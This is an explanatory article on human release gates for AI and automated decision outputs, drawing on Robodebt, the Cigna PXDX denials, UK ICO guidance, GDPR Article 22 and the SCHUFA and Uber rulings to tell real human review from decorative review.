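# Human release gates for AI outputs: giving a reviewer the power to reject, revise or escalate before a person is affected

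## What a release gate is and why it comes before the effect

A human release gate is a point in a workflow where an AI system's output waits until an authorised person acts on it. That person may release, change or reject the output, or pass it to someone with more authority, and it affects no one until they act. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) lists social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit among the fields where organisations now rely on automated decisions. It also warns that adding a person to such a process does not by itself improve the outcome. Much depends on when in the process that person reviews the output and what they have the authority to do.

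### Outputs, effects and three powers

An *output* is anything the system produces that somebody could act on: a score, a recommendation, a draft letter, a decision, or an action such as a payment order. An *effect on a person* begins when the output changes what someone has, owes, may do or must do. A draft refusal has no effect while it stays in the case file, but it does once the claimant receives it, even if the office withdraws it a week later, because by then the claimant may have borrowed money or missed a rent payment.

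Anyone building a gate has to identify when an output takes effect, and it is easy to place that moment too late. If staff follow a risk score nearly every time, the score has in practice fixed the outcome before they open the file, even though it looks like advice. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

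The person at the gate is the *reviewer*. *Rejecting* an output means refusing to release it, so that it has no effect and someone decides the case another way. *Revising* it means changing it, or sending it back to be changed, before release. *Escalating* it means passing the case to a named person with more authority or expertise while the output stays on hold.

A reviewer needs the power to reject, revise and escalate, because each catches errors that the others let through. Suppose a draft decision cuts a claimant's payment because the system has matched them to a stranger's earnings. A reviewer who can only edit may correct a date or soften the wording, but no edit can make the decision sound, and the cut still goes out.

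A reviewer who can reject but not revise cannot fix a draft that has the right result but the wrong amount. The reviewer must either release the error or send the draft back to be redone, and if it goes back to the same software with the same data, it will probably return unchanged. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) alleges a similar problem in Australian care assessments, where it says staff feed data into a program whose result they cannot override. If its account is accurate, a person can win an appeal and still receive the same result, because even the reviewer on appeal can only order a new assessment, which the system again decides.

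Without escalation, a reviewer who has doubts but lacks the knowledge or rank to settle them has to guess. Faults in the rule itself also remain uncorrected, since a reviewer may see the same fault in case after case and be unable to fix it. Escalation depends on the hold, because if the payment stops on Friday whether or not the senior officer has answered, the reviewer has only sent a comment.

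### Approval, monitoring and appeal

People use "human in the loop" for very different roles. Baum and Laux note that it covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting these roles by cause, that is, by what happens if the person does nothing.

Under an approval requirement, which Baum and Laux call a gate, no output takes effect until a person acts. Under monitoring, which they call a switch, the output takes effect by default, and the person may step in to stop or change it. On a widely used scale of automation, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and a level 6 computer gives the human a limited time to veto. If an office's only reviewer is out sick, letters that need approval wait until someone reviews them, while letters that are only monitored go out unreviewed.

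A release gate puts review before a decision affects anyone, however long the review takes. If a batch of decisions is held overnight until someone has reviewed it, mistakes can still be corrected in time. A weekly audit of letters already in the post comes too late for that. As Baum and Laux observe, periodic review changes the system's later behaviour but not the decision already made.

An appeal comes later, and usually only if the affected person asks for it. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. *Human involvement* happens while the decision is being made, and if it is meaningful, the decision is not "solely automated" in the legal sense. *Human intervention* is a safeguard after a solely automated decision with significant effects. It lets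 the affected person ask a human to look at the decision again, with a real possibility of change. The ICO adds that an organisation's own spot checks do not count as intervention, because the affected person does not initiate them. A release gate is a form of involvement, so an office that has an appeals process but no gate offers only intervention, however good that process is. The section on the law covers the legal duties attached to each.

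A reviewer who acts before an AI output affects someone has a chance to prevent harm. But Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared monitor who can step in may protect people better. They are right, so early review can't be assumed to prevent harm. Whether it does depends on the reviewer's powers, time and information.

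### The case for acting first

The EDPS calls the period before an output takes effect the critical window, when an operator can still review the system's behaviour and prevent harm. The simplest reason to use that window is that some harms cannot be remedied. For example, a person who loses their home while their money is missing does not get the home back when the money is refunded.

Appeals also help only the people who make them. To appeal, a person must receive the decision, understand it, learn that they can challenge it, and find the time and nerve to do so. People who depend on a benefit often struggle with several of these steps. The decision also stays in effect during an appeal unless the organisation suspends it. The ICO's draft allows an organisation up to one month to act on a request, and two more if the case is complex, so a person could go three months without a payment they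 were due.

A release gate also puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which must satisfy itself that the output is right before using it. On appeal, the decision already stands, and the person it harmed has to show that it is wrong, often with records that the organisation could have obtained more easily.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of social security. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and ran in various versions until late 2019. Its software used no AI, only record matching and fixed rules, but the question of when a person should look at the result is the same. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times reprinted the inquiry's overview in *Report* (2023).

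The Department of Human Services took each recipient's employer-reported income for the year from the tax office and compared it with what the recipient had declared. Where the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the gap, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, which was often the full financial year. Where the average exceeded what the person could earn in a fortnight before losing benefit, the system treated that fortnight as overpaid and raised a debt.

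The law, however, tied entitlement to what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, stops work, and draws benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the wages come to A$500 each. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 a fortnight, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefit, and the student receives a bill for A$2,600 despite owing nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose writer prepared an expert report for the Commission, explains that students were likely to suffer from this because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

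The department had long used data-matching, but Robodebt changed the work staff did between finding a mismatch and raising a debt. Before Robodebt, the department selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply more specific payment records. Only then could the department raise a debt. Under Robodebt, the department aimed to handle most cases entirely online, with as little staff involvement as possible and preferably none. By the autumn of 2016, it was sending 20,000 notices a week.

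The scheme replaced the officer's inquiry with the recipient's reply, so only the person who would owe a debt could stop it. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Some had moved house since the years in question, and others had stopped checking their online accounts. Those who responded had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, 76 per cent of those in the online process.

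On appeal, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what anyone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging income in the rest, so a successful appeal protected only the person who brought it. This was easier for the department because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The government did not stop raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, when a Federal Court case was about to settle against it.

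The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), put the unlawfully asserted debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The Commonwealth had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. (The Commission's totals differ slightly: A$746 million refunded and A$1.751 billion written off.)

Putting this right has taken longer than the scheme lasted. An initial class action settlement paid group members about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. The catchwords of that judgment, Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, include "fiasco in public administration". According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who chose an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, almost twelve years after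 the online launch.

Compensation, too, went only to people who registered by a deadline. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, though that figure doesn't measure how many would have appealed a debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required supporting material from a medical practitioner for any claim of personal injury. It also covered harm that no payment could undo, with a category for people close to someone who had died, where the assertion of a debt had materially contributed to the death.

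The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that the removal of the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Its 57 recommendations included a clear path to review of automated decisions. The Commission also recommended that staff not recover a debt while a person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. Pausing recovery delays part of the decision's effect, but the person still has to start the dispute.

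To stop Robodebt, a release gate would have needed more than a person in the process. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases, and it also relied on tax office figures to raise a debt when the recipient did not respond. The EDPS describes employees under Robodebt who were formally responsible for validating notices and passed them without proper review. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account of a process designed to do without staff, and the Commission, which heard 115 witnesses, is the better authority. Even if the EDPS were right, the lesson would be the same, because people told to apply the average would have applied it. Before 2015, recipients were protected by an officer who had to look for evidence and could end the matter by finding it.

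Even that officer could not have fixed the rule. The social services department's own lawyers had doubted as early as 2014 that averaging was consistent with the legislation. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis, so a reviewer who escalated the problem would have been reporting it to some of the people involved in hiding it.

A gate that required real inquiry would also have made the scheme far smaller. The department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace of 20,000 a year. Defenders of automation can fairly call this a drawback, though it was probably a modest one here, because the Commission thought that the files officers had already examined had probably yielded most of the overpaid money.

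### When later correction is enough

Not every output should be held for review. If software sends an incoming letter to the wrong team and a clerk forwards it the next morning, having a reviewer check the sorting first would add delay without protecting anyone. Holding an output can also do harm. If a correct grant waits from Friday to Monday, someone goes without money for the weekend.

Correcting an error later is enough when the error does little harm and can be reversed. The ICO tells organisations to consider how far people can reverse or mitigate a decision's impact, and within what time, when deciding how to let them respond to it. The same consideration bears on whether to hold the output at all. For this purpose, an error is reversible if somebody will notice it soon, the correction puts the person back where they were, and they do not have to do most of the work of getting it corrected.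 Robodebt's debts could be reversed in a ledger, but that alone did not make them reversible in this sense.

### Automation bias and an invented benefits office

A reviewer who sees an output before it takes effect, and can reject, revise or escalate it, may still let errors through because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Even a diligent reviewer may focus on what a finished recommendation includes and not search for what it leaves out. Reviewers also find it harder to act on doubts when the system seems more expert than they are. The EDPS cites experimental evidence of the effect even among experienced radiologists, and concludes that, regardless of who signed it, a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

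In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system to draft 400 decisions a day. Of these, 120 refuse or cut a payment, and the other 280 grant, continue or raise one. Five per cent of the drafts are wrong, which makes 20 a day. If errors are equally common in both groups, six are among the refusals and cuts. The other 14 matter too, because an overpayment can later become a debt.

Suppose this invented office has no gate and relies on appeals. Over 250 working days it sends out 1,500 wrong refusals and cuts. If one person in three appealed and every appeal succeeded, 1,000 people would still have the wrong decision at the end of the year, and the other 500 would have had to wait for the right one.

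With a gate, a reviewer sees those six drafts before the claimants do. But they are mixed in with 114 correct ones that have the same format and confident prose. A reviewer who approves all 120 without reading them will be right 95 per cent of the time.

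## Telling a real review from a decorative one

An office cannot tell from approval figures alone whether anyone is reading the drafts. In the invented benefits office, a manager who counted completed reviews would see 120 a day whether the reviewer stopped the six wrong refusals and cuts or clicked "approve" on everything.

In a *real review*, the reviewer weighs the case and can change the outcome before it takes effect. In a *decorative review*, the reviewer either has no power over the outcome or has that power but approves every case. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 122 studies of accountability for applications of large language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

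### Five criteria from the UK regulator

The ICO offers a more usable test in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person whose involvement in a decision is meaningful should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
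- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand how the system works, what it produces and where it can fail;
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The wording of the ICO's criteria may still change. *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, a note from the law firm Freeths, gives 29 May 2026 as the closing date for comments, and no final text appears to have followed by October. The ICO uses the criteria to decide whether a decision is solely automated, but an organisation anywhere can use them to examine its own review step. The next section covers the statutes behind the criteria.

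A reviewer can have either influence or authority without the other. Suppose a clerk in the invented benefits office has a working "reject" button but standing instructions never to press it without a manager's consent. The clerk can influence the outcome but has no authority to do so. The manager has that authority but can't use it if the software posts all letters at noon, with no way to hold back an individual letter.

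The ICO requires the reviewer to act before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. People who design the system do not count as reviewers, because they finish their work before anyone decides a particular case. People who only type in the data do not count either. In one ICO example, a bank's software sets credit limits and staff look at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

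The reviewer should also meet the criteria in every decision about a person. The ICO explains that ad hoc spot-checks are not sufficient because some decisions will go unchecked. If a supervisor in the invented office reads only 12 of the 120 refusals and cuts each day, 108 claimants receive automated decisions, however well the supervisor reads the other 12. About five of the day's six wrong drafts would be among those 108. Sampling is still useful in addition to reviewing every decision, because 12 careful readings may teach the office more about its software than 120 hurried ones.

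The criterion on data directs the reviewer to the information behind the decision, but the error may lie in information that the system never had. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then decides to issue a warning for lateness. If the employee had permission to start late, the data may not show it. A Robodebt reviewer could likewise have checked every figure behind a debt and still approved one that the person did not owe. The ICO calls its list non-exhaustive, so an organisation would be wise to add a requirement to look for missing evidence.

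### Red, amber and green candidates

On the same day, the ICO published a report on automated recruitment. It drew on the regulator's engagement with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Most of these employers believed their software only supported decisions. The software scored candidates for "fit" from their written applications and skills tests, and hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. The employers argued that a person therefore made each decision.

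The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, explains why the regulator disagreed. In its case study, a recruiting manager can see each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, and that these are solely automated decisions even though a human clicked the button.

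The manager had the power to rescue a red candidate and had the answers on screen, but never considered whether the score was right. Reading the green applications more carefully could have revealed weak candidates whom the software scored too high, but not good candidates whom it scored too low, because those were among the reds, where the manager wasn't looking.

One process can therefore give some people a real review and others a decorative one. The manager weighed the green candidates' answers, while the red candidates had only a score. Amber candidates had a review only if the manager happened to open their answers, and without a record for each person, the employer cannot tell afterwards which of them did. An average across all candidates would hide these differences.

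The same thing could happen in the invented benefits office. Suppose the software marks 30 of the 120 refusals and cuts as uncertain, and the reviewer reads those closely but clicks through the other 90, so only 30 claimants get a real review. If errors are equally common in both groups, four or five of the six wrong drafts are among the 90. That number would be lower if the software marked cases well, but its marking would then determine who gets a human judgment.

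The ICO accepts that tools that score applications save labour, and it does not forbid automated rejection. Employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate, or treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards, such as human intervention on request. The second option is open to employers who might object that nobody can read thousands of applications closely, and that managers skimmed paper CVs before software scored them. But employers cannot count a candidate as reviewed if nobody considered that candidate. In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult material such as CVs, and then decides.

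The problem probably extends beyond these employers. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) also notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

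In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They reason that a person can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it, the person knows about the risk and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to.

*Causal power* is the means to intervene in the system or its effects. The reviewer must be able to make a relevant difference, and Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to allow this. A broken stop button is a pseudo-option, and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The EDPS describes a comparable lack of power at Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their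 teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose the right response. The reviewer needs to understand what the software is doing, what they can do about it and what would happen if they did, but they don't need to know everything about the software. Sometimes they also need social or legal knowledge that isn't on the screen. In the invented office, for example, they might need to know that seasonal workers often have one employer listed twice.

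*Self-control*, or agency, means that the reviewer can choose any available course of action and follow it through. Threats, exhaustion and boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Replacing that person would not fix the problem, because the job causes it.

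*Fitting intentions* means the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A reviewer whose bonus depends on emptying the queue may care more about emptying it than about making the right decisions.

The ICO's test covers three things that these conditions leave out. It requires review before a decision takes effect, whereas Sterz and colleagues also count reversing faulty decisions as oversight, so a person could meet all four conditions while correcting letters that claimants had already received. The ICO also requires meaningful involvement in each decision, while the four conditions only describe the person doing the job. The recruiting manager might have had the power, knowledge, concentration and goodwill to judge any candidate and still have left the red ones unread. Finally, the ICO imposes a duty to keep a record, which none of the four conditions includes.

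Sterz and colleagues cover attention and motive, which the ICO's five criteria omit. A trained reviewer with full authority and the whole file could meet most of those criteria and still be too tired to concentrate at the end of a long shift. Their requirement of epistemic access is also broader than the ICO's criterion on data, because it covers whatever the reviewer needs to know, including facts that the system left out. Neither list names time as a separate requirement, although a reviewer needs it to absorb the evidence and think about it.

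The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, which Sterz and colleagues call one of several possible accounts. They also report mixed evidence on human oversight in general. People accept wrong outputs and override right ones, though studies have also found operators who caught a machine's errors. Intentions are also hard to observe, but an outsider can more easily find out what the organisation measures and rewards.

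### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to report on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected certain claims. Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Typically, a nurse screens the claim, then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests.

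Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to compare claims with a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. The software flagged mismatches, and medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. Over two months in 2022, according to documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

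One denial was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

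Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it repeatedly declined to give further details. It also said that the review came after treatment and so denied nobody care, which is a fair point, although the patient still faced the bill. A former executive disputed Cigna's account of the system's purpose, because the company had previously been paying these claims. An internal presentation from 2014 supports him in at least one instance, estimating that adding a nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

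If the reporting is right, Cigna's doctors would have met several of the ICO's criteria on paper. They were medically qualified, acted before the denial went out, and had formal authority to approve or refuse. But they did not see the patient's records, so they could not consider the evidence for the claim and lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases, which gave them a reason to sign quickly but no obvious reason to look for mistakes.

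Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the tool. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only licensed health professionals to deny treatment as medically unnecessary. On that requirement, he wrote that doctors who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even provide oversight.

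The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true, because at that stage a court generally assumes that the alleged facts are true. In the one factual dispute it examined, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California sided with Cigna, finding that three of the six named plaintiffs' insurance claims had not gone through PXDX. Those three could not pursue the legal claims about the tool. The others could continue with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) describes these as resting on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

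In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". The label matters little for judging the review, since a simple list can settle the outcome before a doctor signs. The plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Their allegations remain unproven.

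### Quasi-automation and the moral crumple zone

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the term *quasi-automation* for people making decisions under the influence of a system's recommendations. The researcher Ben Wagner wrote about quasi-automation in 2019. The EDPS's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

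Frequent agreement is weak evidence of quasi-automation, because careful officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Influence is a poor test too, since a recommendation that influenced nobody would be useless. A better test is whether the reviewer had their own grounds for the outcome and would have objected if the same file had arrived with the opposite recommendation. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors had no file in front of them on which to base an objection.

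Reviewers may also stay silent when they have grounds to object. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, which means that the organisation using the system should treat it as if it operated on its own and build effective oversight around it.

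When a quasi-automated decision goes wrong, the person who signed it is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human closest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system, even if that person had little control over what happened.

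The idea only partly fits Cigna. Van Terheyden's letter carried a medical director's signature, and he first suspected that this doctor had not taken much care with his case. He could not see the list, the batches or the scorecards, which the company had designed. But the doctors, who as professionals signed medical judgments they had not made, were not blameless, though the lawsuit names the company.

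Sterz and colleagues give a reason why blaming the reviewer is often unfair. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. On their account, an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. An organisation therefore cannot fairly hold a reviewer responsible for the result unless it provides the power and information needed to make the decision.

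Reviewers may themselves sense when a review is decorative. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are participants' views of their own role, and outsiders may judge them more harshly. A reviewer who feels little connection to the outcome may also stop trying to affect it, though this is conjecture.

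### Questions to ask of an existing review step

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "fictional human oversight" to describe review in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. They want organisations to test reviewers' power directly, including whether reviewers have enough protection to disagree. Their article is a perspective piece with no new data, but the recruitment and Cigna cases both support the advice.

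They also warn that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be performing well or the review may be a formality. Override rates and seeded errors, which a later section explains, help distinguish the two. An outsider can start with the questions below, using existing records and some time watching a reviewer work.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the output wait for the reviewer? | Times of review and dispatch for a sample of cases, and a trial in which the reviewer leaves a test case untouched to see whether it goes out |
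| Does every affected person get a review? | A record for each case, with reading times and opened files compared between high and low scores, or between grants and refusals |
| What happens when the reviewer says no? | The most recent rejected outputs, followed through to what each person finally received |
| Can the reviewer see enough to disagree? | The reviewer's own screen, including whether it gives access to the original documents and any way to obtain missing ones |
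| Is there time to think? | Actual time per case, set against the time a competent colleague needs to decide the same case without seeing the recommendation |
| What does the organisation reward? | Targets, scorecards and bonus rules, and what happened to the last reviewer who slowed the queue or overrode the system |
| Who answers for a wrong decision? | Written responsibilities and the last incident report, including whether it examined the software and workload or only the person who signed |

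## What the law requires of the reviewer

None of the main laws on automated decisions requires a person to approve every AI output, and they differ in what they regulate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts serious decisions that an organisation takes without real human involvement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system's maker to build it so that people can oversee it. The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in February 2026 replaced it with rules that often let an organisation choose between real human review before a decision and safeguards after it. California gives most businesses a similar choice, but health insurers have almost none.

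| Law | Decisions it covers | What the reviewer must be able to do | When the review happens | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Change the decision, with the authority and competence to do so | Before the decision, or afterwards on request where an exception permits automation | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kinds of decision | Influence the decision in a meaningful way, or reconsider it | Before the decision or afterwards on request, usually at the organisation's choice | 5 February 2026 |
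| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Uses of high-risk systems, including in hiring, credit and benefits | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | While the system is in use, with no general duty to review each output first | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's rules on automated decision technology | Businesses' decisions on lending, housing, education, work and healthcare | Interpret the output, weigh it with other information and change the decision | Before the decision, or afterwards on appeal | 1 January 2027 |
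| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions to deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | Decide medical necessity, as a licensed clinician | Before the refusal | 1 January 2025 |

### Article 22 and the power to change a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, as does Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber rulings discussed below. The organisation must therefore comply even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests a right that a person has to claim.

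An organisation may automate such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises the automation must itself contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

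If none of these exceptions applies, the decision needs a real reviewer. The GDPR does not define "solely", so organisations rely on guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. These require a reviewer who has the "authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. They also warn organisations against fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

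Authority and competence are separate requirements. A senior manager may be entitled to reverse any decision but not know what a risk score of 0.7 means, while an analyst who understands the score may need permission to depart from it. Neither would be a sufficient reviewer under the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding law, but courts and regulators rely on them heavily.

Article 22 sets no deadline for the review. But the reviewer has to take part in a decision to keep it outside the article, so a check made after the decision letter has gone out comes too late. That check can only serve as the human intervention that the article's exceptions require.

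If the invented benefits office were in the EU, Article 22 would cover all 400 of its daily decisions, not just the 120 refusals and cuts, because the guidelines give both entitlement to a social benefit and its denial as examples of legal effects. The office would need either meaningful review of every draft or a national law that authorised automation. Germany has such a law in its social code, which allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if nothing about the individual case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also take into account relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. A person or system still has to identify the cases that call for an official.

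In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that automated decisions can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made them. This would weaken a common argument against relying on the contract exception. This data protection proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus that changed the AI Act's dates, and it had not become law when the Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2026.

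### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A reviewer with full authority can still come too late if an earlier automated step has in effect settled the matter. The Court of Justice dealt with this in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after she received a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

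SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with a poor score a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract.

The Court wanted to close a gap in borrowers' protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the borrower an explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The bank could not give a full one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

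The judgment did not define how much reliance is too much, so national courts must decide case by case. A bank would probably face less legal risk if its loan officers examined income and spending for themselves and sometimes lent to people with poor scores. The ruling also matters to suppliers. Suppose the invented benefits office bought fraud scores from an outside company and cut payments almost every time a score was high. The company might then be making automated decisions about claimants it had never dealt with, even if an official signed each letter.

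### Uber's risk team in Kraków

Drivers backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union sued Uber in Amsterdam over accounts it had closed for alleged fraud, and the courts had to decide whether Uber's team of reviewers made a real difference. According to a summary by the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated, following internal protocols and using its own experience. Two of the team's employees had to agree before an account could be closed. The court of first instance accepted in 2021 that this was meaningful human intervention, so the drivers lost on this point.

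On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, another law firm's account, explains that the software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that Uber's protocols required staff to analyse other facts before confirming it. But Uber did not explain to the court how its staff had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

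According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the risk team was in Kraków, and Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whose accounts the team had closed or restored based on a conversation with them after a temporary block. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side.

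The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which was not disputed, and the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. The court did not make interviews compulsory, and an interview does not guarantee that the reviewer has an open mind. But this interview was the only evidence in the four cases that a member of staff had sought information beyond what the software supplied.

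Uber lost because it could not prove what the Kraków team had done, not because the court found that the team had never opened a file. On paper, Uber's procedure was better than many, with written protocols and two reviewers who both had to agree. An organisation that wants a court to accept its human review therefore needs evidence from individual cases, including some in which a reviewer disagreed with the software and the outcome changed.

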